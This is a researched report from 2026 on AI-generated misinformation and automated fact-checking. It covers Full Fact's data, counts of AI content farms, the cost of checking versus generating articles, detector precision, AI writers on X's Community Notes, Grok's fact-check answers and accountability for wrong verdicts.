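Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks. That is a large change from the 2024 general election campaign, when Press Gazette's *Politicians claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact checkers* reported that Full Fact saw "relatively few signs" of deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) gaining traction.

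The claims fact-checkers review are a poor sample of what circulates online, because fact-checkers look for claims that are probably wrong, widely seen and possible to check. The share recorded as AI-generated could rise because there are more AI fakes or because editors have become more interested in them. The recorded share could also be too low. A faked video may contain visible errors, but a false article from a language model looks like any other, so a fact-checker may refute it without recording it as AI-generated.

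*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study of fact-checked images, found that simpler methods than AI generation, especially putting a genuine picture in a false context, still accounted for most cases when its data ended in November 2023. Even now, more than three-quarters of Full Fact's checks concern something other than AI-generated content.

### What the British sample contained

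Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examines 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. People in Britain saw them tens of millions of times. The items include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. The detectors that read only an article's text would be no use against the videos, audio or images.

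The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (84%) gave a substantially false or misleading picture, while the other 18 were wrong only in some narrow respect. Using a model of harm from an earlier four-year research project, they rated 46 items (41%) as having a real potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, and 66 (59%) as having little or none. The possible harms fall into eight fields, including social unrest, fraud, damage to health and belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers counted 39 potential outcomes affecting all or much of society, and ten affecting a particular community, such as Jews, Muslims or trans people.

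These ratings describe what an item could do, and the study did not measure how many people believed or acted on it. The 41% also can't be applied to AI content in general, because the researchers describe their dataset as a snapshot rather than an exhaustive sample. Still, the split suggests that a fact-checker who treated every AI fake as urgent would spend more than half of their effort on items with little potential for harm.

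### Counts of AI content sites

Websites are easier to count than individual falsehoods. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues listed 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages on 17 March 2026. A site must meet four conditions, none of which requires its content to be false: AI produces a substantial part of the content, there is little human oversight, an ordinary reader could think journalists produced it, and the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

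NewsGuard, which runs the list, says that the total more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. That monthly rate must be recent, because going from just under 1,500 sites to 3,006 in a year takes only about 125 new ones a month. Part of the increase in the rate may come from better searching, since NewsGuard now uses detection software from Pangram Labs to find candidates. Its analysts still review the results to remove false positives.

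The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has counted far more AI-generated news sites than NewsGuard. He had identified about 75 by May 2024, according to The Media Online. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* gives a later total of more than 4,000, at least 100 of them in English. By July 2026 he had found more than 15,000 in French, according to Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. His French list is five times as long as NewsGuard's for 16 languages, so neither can be complete. The totals depend on the definition used and on how hard someone looks.

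Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, an average of 25 or more each. Investigating an operator may therefore achieve more than judging articles one at a time. Many of the sites translate or paraphrase real journalism to earn advertising money, and much of what they publish may be accurate.

The number of sites is also a poor measure of readership. GESTE, an association of French online publishers, studied the audience with the measurement company Médiamétrie and reports that visitors viewed only a third as many pages each as on the comparison sites (GESTE, 2026). Other operators claim large audiences. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites, filled them with AI content and claimed 50 million page views a month. Two weeks later the company halted publication, at least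 temporarily (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*).

### The price of an article and the price of a check

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of generating a false or misleading article with the cost of checking it. Seven language models generated articles on 60 topics from recent news. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web and checked the articles' claims and the people and institutions named in them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check.

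| Model that wrote the article | Generation (cents) | Check (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| Overall | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

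The ratio varies so much because the generating models differ widely in price. The most expensive generator cost over 30 times as much as the cheapest, while the cost of a check varied only by a factor of 1.4. The study used the same checker throughout, so the ratio of 169 comes from comparing one of the cheapest models on the market with an agent built on a much more expensive one, although a defender can buy cheap models too.

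The generation costs come from the models' API responses, but the checking costs are estimates. Huang and colleagues priced each web search at 2.5 cents, the rate of a commercial search service, and the model at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. They estimated token counts from the length of the agent's transcripts. Of the estimated 17.86 cents per article, the model accounts for 6.40 and searches for 11.46, which covers between four and five searches. If searching were free, as it nearly is for a company with its own search engine, the overall ratio of checking cost to generation cost would fall from 12.4 to about 4.4.

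A cheaper procedure could close the rest of the gap. FIRE, the system that searches only when its confidence is low, cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 and model costs by a factor of 7.6 in its developers' tests. The same savings applied to these figures would lower the cost of a check to about 1.5 cents, roughly the price of an article. This estimate is optimistic for newly invented falsehoods, which a model can't judge without searching.

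The averages leave out other costs for both attacker and defender. An attacker may also have to pay for refusals and unusable outputs, and needs accounts, websites or advertising to put an article in front of readers. A defender needs people to read the agent's report and decide whether to trust it. A paid check also may not produce an answer, because the agent could search only public information and some of the articles would have required an expert or unpublished data.

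### When one check serves many articles

At the average prices, 10,000 articles would cost about $145 to generate and $1,786 to check one by one. If they all repeat the same claim, one 18-cent check might be enough, provided that claim matching links the other articles to that check.

Suppose that N articles contain D different falsehoods, a check costs c, and matching recognises a share h of the repeats. If every unrecognised repeat gets its own check, the total is

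cost = c · [D + (1 − h) · (N − D)]

plus a small amount for the matching itself. The best monolingual system in the SemEval competition found a correct fact-check for 96% of posts. With h = 0.96, the bill for 10,000 articles depends mainly on how many different falsehoods they contain:

| Different falsehoods | Articles that need a check | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 401 | $72 |
| 100 | 496 | $89 |
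| 5,000 | 5,200 | $929 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,786 |

An attacker can therefore waste more of a fact-checker's money by varying the story than by varying the wording. People already publish this way for other reasons. Full Fact investigated a flood of invented Facebook stories about British politicians performing touching acts of kindness. The example it describes paired an AI-generated picture with an anecdote that seems to be pure fiction. A fact-check of one such anecdote doesn't debunk the next one. Acting against the source did work. After the investigation, Facebook's owner, Meta, removed some of the most prolific accounts.

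The saving also fails with articles that mix true and false claims, because a match may settle one sentence and leave another falsehood unchecked. If the verdict on the shared claim is wrong, matching will attach it to all 10,000 articles, whereas separate checks might reach different verdicts.

Finally, other systems have to use the fact-check once it exists. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online, and the chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject.

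### Where human review becomes the limit

Even the full $1,786 is a small sum for a social-media company or a large newsroom. Staff time is harder to find. Reviewing 10,000 of the agent's reports at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, that would cost $50,000, which is 28 times the agent's bill. Halving the price of web searches would barely change the total.

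Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) reports more than 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025. At that rate, 10,000 separate articles would take the organisation about 13 years to check. During the 2024 election campaign, its software analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts, containing over 136 million words, and its staff produced about 217 verdicts. That is about one verdict for every 660 items, so much of the work consists of choosing what to leave out. Many of the other items will have needed no new verdict, because they contained no claim worth checking or one that staff had already dealt with.

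Machine-written articles could make it harder to choose which items to check. In the VEX-Bench tests, invented stories often cited real institutions such as the US Federal Reserve but attributed their statements to people who don't exist. A named official at a well-known institution makes a claim look worth checking, and confirming that the person doesn't exist may take a phone call. If reviewers simply start with the most alarming and official-looking items, the people who produce those items control how the reviewers spend their time.

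### False alarms among rare falsehoods

A platform that wants to check only suspicious posts can run a detector first. Suppose the platform receives a million posts, 1% of them false, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 false posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts are false, a precision of about 15%.

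In general, with a share p of posts false, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

To reach a precision of 90% in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only 1,000 true posts, so its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, fifty times lower. The detectors discussed in the last two sections have far higher rates on unfamiliar material.

It is also hard to prove that a detector has a low false-positive rate. If it flags none of 100 true articles, its false-positive rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 true articles without a false alarm, and those articles have to resemble the posts that the platform receives.

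How serious the problem is depends on p, and published estimates of p differ more than 100-fold. In *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem* (2020), Allen, Howland and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, including television, and about 1% of the news they consumed. They identified fake news by its publisher, so they missed false stories from ordinary outlets and private individuals. A 2025 project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe on Very Large Online Platforms*, searched six platforms for posts on subjects that attract misinformation. Weighted by views, about 20% of the relevant posts on TikTok contained misinformation, compared with 2% on LinkedIn. These shares are much higher than the 2020 estimate partly because the search terms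 picked out contentious subjects.

| Share of items that are false | Precision with a 5% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 90% precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15% | 3% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.5% |

The same detector could thus be useful on TikTok posts about vaccines but useless on a general feed. Filtering posts by subject before running the detector makes sense, although it misses falsehoods on subjects nobody thought to include.

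A second check also helps. Having the fact-checking agent examine all 58,500 flagged posts would cost about $10,400 at VEX-Bench prices. Suppose the agent also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the detector's. It would then correctly label 8,100 posts as false and wrongly label 2,475 true ones as false, a precision of 77%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. The Qwen and Gemma judges in the Tribunal study usually made the same mistakes, and both the detector and the agent could mistake a true but surprising story for a false one.

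Precision alone is a bad measure of how well a platform is coping, because more machine-written falsehoods would improve it. If the number of false posts in the example rose tenfold to 100,000 and nothing else changed, the detector would flag 90,000 of them along with the same 49,500 true posts, and precision would rise from 15% to 65%. But the reviewers' queue would more than double, to 139,500 posts, and the detector would miss 10,000 false posts instead of 1,000.

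### Whether extra supply finds an audience

None of this shows that the public would see more falsehoods. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out because of their politics or their distrust of institutions. If demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume, increasing the supply should have little effect.

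They were similarly sceptical of fears that AI would make falsehoods better written or tailor them to each reader. Better writing may add little because crude falsehoods already satisfy the people who want them, and because reliable outlets can use the same tools. A tailored message is no use unless it reaches its intended reader, and the evidence that tailoring persuades people was limited.

How many false posts a user sees depends heavily on how platforms select what to show. In the million-post example, suppose a user sees 100 posts a day. If the feed picked posts at random, a tenfold rise in false posts would raise the number this user sees from one a day to about nine. If users and ranking systems picked posts purely by interest, and the new falsehoods were no more interesting than the old ones, false posts would mostly displace each other and the user would still see about one. Real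 feeds fall somewhere in between. The second case also assumes fixed demand, but a producer who can generate thousands of versions and promote the few that attract clicks may be able to make falsehoods more interesting.

Critics of the reassuring view object that low average exposure can hide serious harm. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied to researchers who play down misinformation in general in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Misinformation Poses a Bigger Threat to Democracy Than You Might Think*. A false claim that convinces a small, determined minority can matter a great deal, as the claims of a stolen American election did in 2021. Exposure may also be low partly because of the defences. If platforms reduce the reach of what fact-checkers flag, the small audience for flagged items does not show that fact-checkers are unnecessary.

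Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, found that stories flagged by fact-checkers made up only 0.3% of views of vaccine-related links in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, many of them factually accurate and from mainstream outlets, did 46 times as much to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. These findings support the claim that outright falsehoods reach few people, but they also mean that counting falsehoods leaves out most of the misleading content. A language model can write a slanted but accurate story as cheaply as a false one.

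Later cases show that AI-generated material can attract large audiences. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels with synthetic presenters and scripts written by language models. One of the network's videos claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. In 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), it drew hundreds of thousands of views within days, though Connolly won.

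Two billion views indicate that people do watch the extra supply, but total attention may still be limited. The viewers were already interested in the war and might otherwise have watched something just as misleading. Nobody has yet measured how much AI has changed total exposure to falsehoods. The evidence on supply is firmer. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. After adopting them, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study did not establish that more people read the site.

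Falsehoods could also do harm by creating doubt, even among people who don't believe them. In a YouGov poll of British adults for Full Fact in March 2026, 80% said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 27% (about a fifth of everyone polled) said it had affected how likely they were to vote. But people are not very good at explaining their own behaviour, and the poll doesn't distinguish the effect of misinformation from the effect of frequent warnings about it.

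### Fact-checkers as the audience

The argument from demand applies to ordinary readers, who can ignore what doesn't interest them. Fact-checkers are easier to reach because their job is to look at suspicious material. *Operation Overload* (2024), a report by the Finnish research company CheckFirst and the organisation Reset Tech, describes a pro-Russian campaign of the same name that took advantage of this. Anonymous senders emailed newsrooms and fact-checkers, or tagged them on X, with links to fabricated videos and images and a request to verify them. The campaign approached more than 800 organisations.

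The two organisations concluded that the campaign aimed to use up fact-checkers' time and to get its stories into respectable outlets as debunks. A fact-checker who received one of these emails could give the fake its first real audience by publishing a check, but ignoring it could leave the claim unanswered if it later spread.

The campaign's output grew as it took up AI tools. The researchers counted 230 different pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024 (about 19 a month) and 587 in the eight months to May 2025 (about 73 a month), and found that AI tools had helped to make most of the later ones. The later total is far below the 10,000 articles in the calculations above, but it is more than three-quarters of what Full Fact publishes in a year. A campaign can therefore fill a small fact-checking team's week with far fewer than 10,000 articles, provided they are plausible.

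Most of the campaign's posts attracted little genuine attention, but a fake E! News video from February 2025 got millions of views after Elon Musk shared it. The video claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. A team could reasonably have decided to ignore the campaign's material, given how little attention earlier posts had received, but it would then have ignored that video too. Fact-checking organisations can reduce wasted effort by sharing what they receive, so that one of them examines each fake while the others wait to see whether it spreads.

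## Use by fact-checkers and platforms

Fact-checking organisations mostly use software to find claims, while some platforms now let it write corrections or answer users directly. The British charity Full Fact built Full Fact AI for its own staff and now licenses it to others. The tool finds the claims, and people decide every verdict.

### Full Fact AI, from a sentence to a published check

The system monitors newspapers, television, radio, podcasts, online video, social media and Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. It converts speech to text, splits everything into sentences and processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025).

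A version of BERT then labels claims by type, such as claims about quantities or causes, and the system drops predictions. Full Fact reports that this labelling reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Other models identify the speaker, sort articles into 17 topics and score each claim for check-worthiness. Newer generative models can also estimate a claim's potential harm. Nyariki (2025) explains in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that the estimate depends on how wrong the claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it.

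Each morning the staff see the highest-scoring claims grouped by topic. The rest of the work is largely manual. A fact-checker chooses a claim, traces any statistics to their source, asks the person who made the claim to respond where appropriate, and writes the article, which colleagues then review. In one case the ranking brought up a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which also printed a correction.

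After a fact-check is published, the software looks for repeats of the claim. Full Fact's first matcher compared embeddings but often confused different people or places, so the team added a component that recognises names and trained a second model to judge each pair. It has since added a generative model, which needs far fewer training examples. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact-checking with AI* reports 10 million comparisons a day, of which only dozens are genuine matches. At that volume, a false-positive rate of just 0.001% would add about 100 false alerts a day, twice the number of genuine matches if there were 50.

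More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use the tools. These figures don't measure the tools' accuracy or show how many important claims the ranking misses.

Researchers usually aim to automate more of the process. *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier surveys to describe a pipeline that includes a verdict and an explanation, and most benchmarks score the verdict. Full Fact's team, however, wrote in 2025 that it never asks a model whether a claim is true. Das and colleagues expected practical use to come from people and software working together, and they criticised researchers for testing components separately instead of testing whether a tool helps with the whole job.

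They also described adoption as still "in its infancy". By 2025, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). But the most common uses were research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), which an ordinary chatbot can do, so the survey is not evidence that these organisations have adopted systems that predict verdicts.

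### Funding and Meta's programme

The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The total is still more than double what it was ten years earlier.

Money is the larger worry. Of the organisations that described their finances to the International Fact-Checking Network in February 2026, 76% called themselves vulnerable or in crisis. Revenue had fallen at 45.3% of organisations, and 38.3% had cut staff. These figures may understate the problem, because organisations that had already closed could not answer.

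On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, which paid professionals to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. It has turned to notes written by users there instead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Full Fact (2025), a partner in the programme since 2019, rejects the accusation and says that Meta offered no proof.

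As of early 2026, the programme had formally ended only in the United States, according to the network's report. Of the organisations surveyed, 56.2% had taken part in 2025, down from 61.4% the year before. The average share of organisations' revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% to 34.3%. More than a third of participants received over half of their income from Meta, so many would probably close if Meta ended the programme in other countries.

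The damage within the United States is harder to measure. Duke's count of American projects fell only from 65 to 61 during 2025, while Nyariki reports that nearly a third of accredited organisations closed. The figures cover different groups, since Duke also counts unaccredited projects. Other companies have also cut their support. Google withdrew funding that had brought Full Fact more than £1 million in a year, much of it for the AI work described above.

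### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes on X relies on volunteers instead of professionals. A contributor writes a short note about a post, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

The method, called matrix factorisation, estimates each rating as

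predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program finds the values that best reproduce all past ratings, and in practice f_u closely follows the rater's political leaning.

Suppose that 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = 1) judge two notes, with "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. All the left-leaning raters and none of the others like note A. Note B pleases 70% of each group. A simple vote would favour note A by 80% to 70%. With μ = 0.3 and equally generous raters, the formula gives these values instead:

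| | Share of "helpful" ratings | Viewpoint f_n | Helpfulness score i_n |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Note A | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |

The viewpoint term accounts for note A's one-sided support, so note B gets the higher score. The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, and a note effectively needs about ten ratings before X displays it. Most notes never receive a final decision.

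This procedure measures agreement rather than truth, so an accurate note stays hidden if one political side rejects it. The notes that do appear have a good record on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. X's team cites a 2024 study, which predates X's decision to let software write notes, in which 97% of the examined notes on that subject were entirely accurate.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI writers to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the system at X, describe the entry test. It covers a writer's 50 most recent trial notes:

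- At least 95% must contain working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse.
- A model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion must give enough of them good scores.

None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published a note for rating.

An admitted writer earns its daily quota through its hit rate:

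hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all recent notes

The hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human contributors still rate every note, and X applies the same formula to all notes, no matter who wrote them.

AI's share of the Community Notes displayed on X grew quickly. In the first months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of displayed notes each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, X's own system, Community Writer, wrote 52% alone.

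Whether AI-written notes are better than human ones depends on which notes are compared. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

| Study | Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
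|---|---|---:|---:|
| R Street Institute | Displayed, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | Displayed, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Average score among people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| R Street Institute | Median time to a decision | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The first row exaggerates the AI writers' advantage. About 18% of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8%. AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have already questioned.

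The comparison in the second row is unfair to the AI writer because X let it see a post only after enough users had flagged it. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes. The comparison in the third row removes most of this difference and is the best evidence that raters modestly prefer the AI notes. This preference was weakest among right-leaning raters and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

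X has since given successful writers access to much larger lists of posts, including some that only one user has questioned. In June 2026 the Community Writer was first with a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. Half of the posts on the largest list were still more than three hours old when they appeared there, and by then a popular falsehood may have reached most of its audience.

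Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in the year after launch, and no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a displayed note. But some people may not have written a note because an AI writer had already written one. If the Community Writer's 52% share in June still held in September, all other writers together produced about 11% fewer displayed notes than people alone had produced before the launch. AI notes therefore seem likely to have replaced some human ones.

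All three studies measure how people rated the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. X trains one of the Community Writer's two models on what raters found helpful, so a mistake that raters on both sides tend to miss could become more common. Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to rate drafts by Grok, X's chatbot, and suggest improvements, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

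### Asking Grok

Many users skip the notes and ask a chatbot. Someone who replies to a post with "@grok is this true?" usually gets a public answer within seconds. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in their main analysis, only 3.3% carried a displayed Community Note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note, although other research they cite found that its answers often reach few people. *Asking Grok* (2026) also reports little overlap between the posts people ask about and those with notes.

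Grok rated as true 51% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Community Notes doesn't help users who doubt an accurate post, because X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

It is less clear how often the chatbots are right. The next table combines two versions of the study by Renault and colleagues with a check by Wack and Warren.

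| Comparison | Posts or requests | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok and fact-checkers, earlier version | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers, earlier version | 100 | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with each other, earlier version | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok and fact-checkers, later version | 188 | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers with each other, later version | 188 | 59.3% |
| Perplexity with Grok's "true" verdicts | 177 | 84.2% |
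| Perplexity with Grok's "false" verdicts | 178 | 79.8% |

The professionals disagreed with each other almost as often as Grok disagreed with them, so an agreement rate of 58% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42%. In the later version, Grok agreed with the professionals about as often as another fact-checker would. These posts may have been unusually hard to judge, and Grok has changed since.

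The results in the last two rows look better partly because they leave out Grok's "mixed" verdicts and the claims that Perplexity could not resolve. Renault and colleagues found that the two chatbots gave opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time on a broader set of posts. Agreement between chatbots is also weak evidence of accuracy if both rely on the same websites.

Users often can't check Grok's answers, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes some answers about the Middle East conflict in which Grok failed to detect manipulated material, and others that were correct and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh.

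AI note writers also frequently cite Reuters, Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check. Automated checking therefore depends partly on organisations that are losing money, and only 2.9% of those surveyed have a formal agreement with an AI company. In June 2026 Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, complained that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

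### Caulfield's agent

Digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield thinks AI agents have already overtaken manual work. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built and tuned on about 200 examples. In November 2026 he left it to check 82 photographs from X overnight. He reviewed the results the next morning and judged them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

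One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview implying that they first met around 2009. It also identified copies of the game's Xbox edition on the shelf, and that edition didn't go on sale until June 2005. In another case, the agent found the original photograph behind a doctored picture of the wrestler John Cena.

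These examples show that an agent can do detailed investigative work without supervision. Full Fact's team doubted this in February 2025, writing that no model could reliably determine whether a claim was true and that even the most advanced AI did not come close to human reasoning. That judgement predates current agents and is no longer a good argument against using them.

The examples don't establish that agents outperform fact-checkers. Caulfield built the agent, judged its work alone and gave no error count. Nobody else checked the same photographs. Even if all 82 checks were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Many of the checks also relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar pictures, which is useful but is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle newly invented falsehoods.

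Fact-checking also needs people for reasons that don't depend on how well a model reasons. Someone has to ask the speaker for a response, talk to witnesses and persuade a newspaper to correct its story, and some evidence isn't online. Caulfield himself says the agent's work "requires human validation", and he expects fact-checkers to supervise such systems by the middle of 2027. Most of the profession expects AI to do less. In the network's survey, 73% thought it would play a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% thought it would take the lead.

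A controlled comparison would need a random sample of new items, including true ones, with written claims as well as pictures. Professionals working alone, the agent working alone and professionals reviewing the agent's work would each check them. A separate panel would then judge the verdicts and evidence without knowing who had produced them. The researchers should report false alarms, missed falsehoods and undecided cases separately, and count the time spent on review. If each group checked different items, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy would require about 435 items per group. Analysing previously fact-checked items separately would also help.

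### Smaller languages

Fact-checkers publish in 70 languages, but Full Fact's tools work only in English, French and Arabic. In the network's survey, 36.5% of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle to using AI. The generative model in Full Fact's matcher may help, because a team can adapt it to a new language with fewer labelled examples.

The large studies of chatbots provide little evidence on this problem. The counts of requests to Grok used English phrases, and the news test by Suzgun and colleagues covered English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, all of which have many millions of speakers. Good results in those languages may not hold in Latvian or Somali, where a search may find only a few reliable pages.

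AI note writers can write in any language their model knows, but a note still needs about ten ratings from people with different viewpoints, and a small language community may not have enough active raters. Indicator also warns that the languages and topics they currently cover depend on how a few operators have set up their systems.

### Responsibility for a wrong verdict

When a fact-checking organisation makes a mistake, readers know whom to contact. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network must publish their methods, funding and corrections policy. They also face legal risk, and 20.4% of the organisations surveyed reported lawsuits in 2025.

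Responsibility for a Community Note is more divided. An often pseudonymous operator runs the AI writer, volunteers approve its note, and X's formula determines whether the note is displayed. If an accurate post gets a false note, the post's author can't point to one person who made the decision. Contributors can still vote down a displayed note, but people who have already read it may never find out.

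Grok answers without a vote, and the company that supplies the answer is the obvious one to hold responsible. Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims and asked the companies about the errors. X did not respond. OpenAI and Google objected that the test had used developer access, and in Google's case outdated models, instead of the products most people use. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people sue AI companies for harm their products cause, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. Such a law would be most useful to someone whom a chatbot had falsely accused. It would be less useful when a wrong verdict slightly misled a million readers, because none of them could show much damage.

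An organisation that publishes automated verdicts could make its errors easier to correct by recording the evidence, the model version and the approver for each verdict. It would also need a list of every post to which claim matching had attached the verdict, so that it could apply a correction to all of them.
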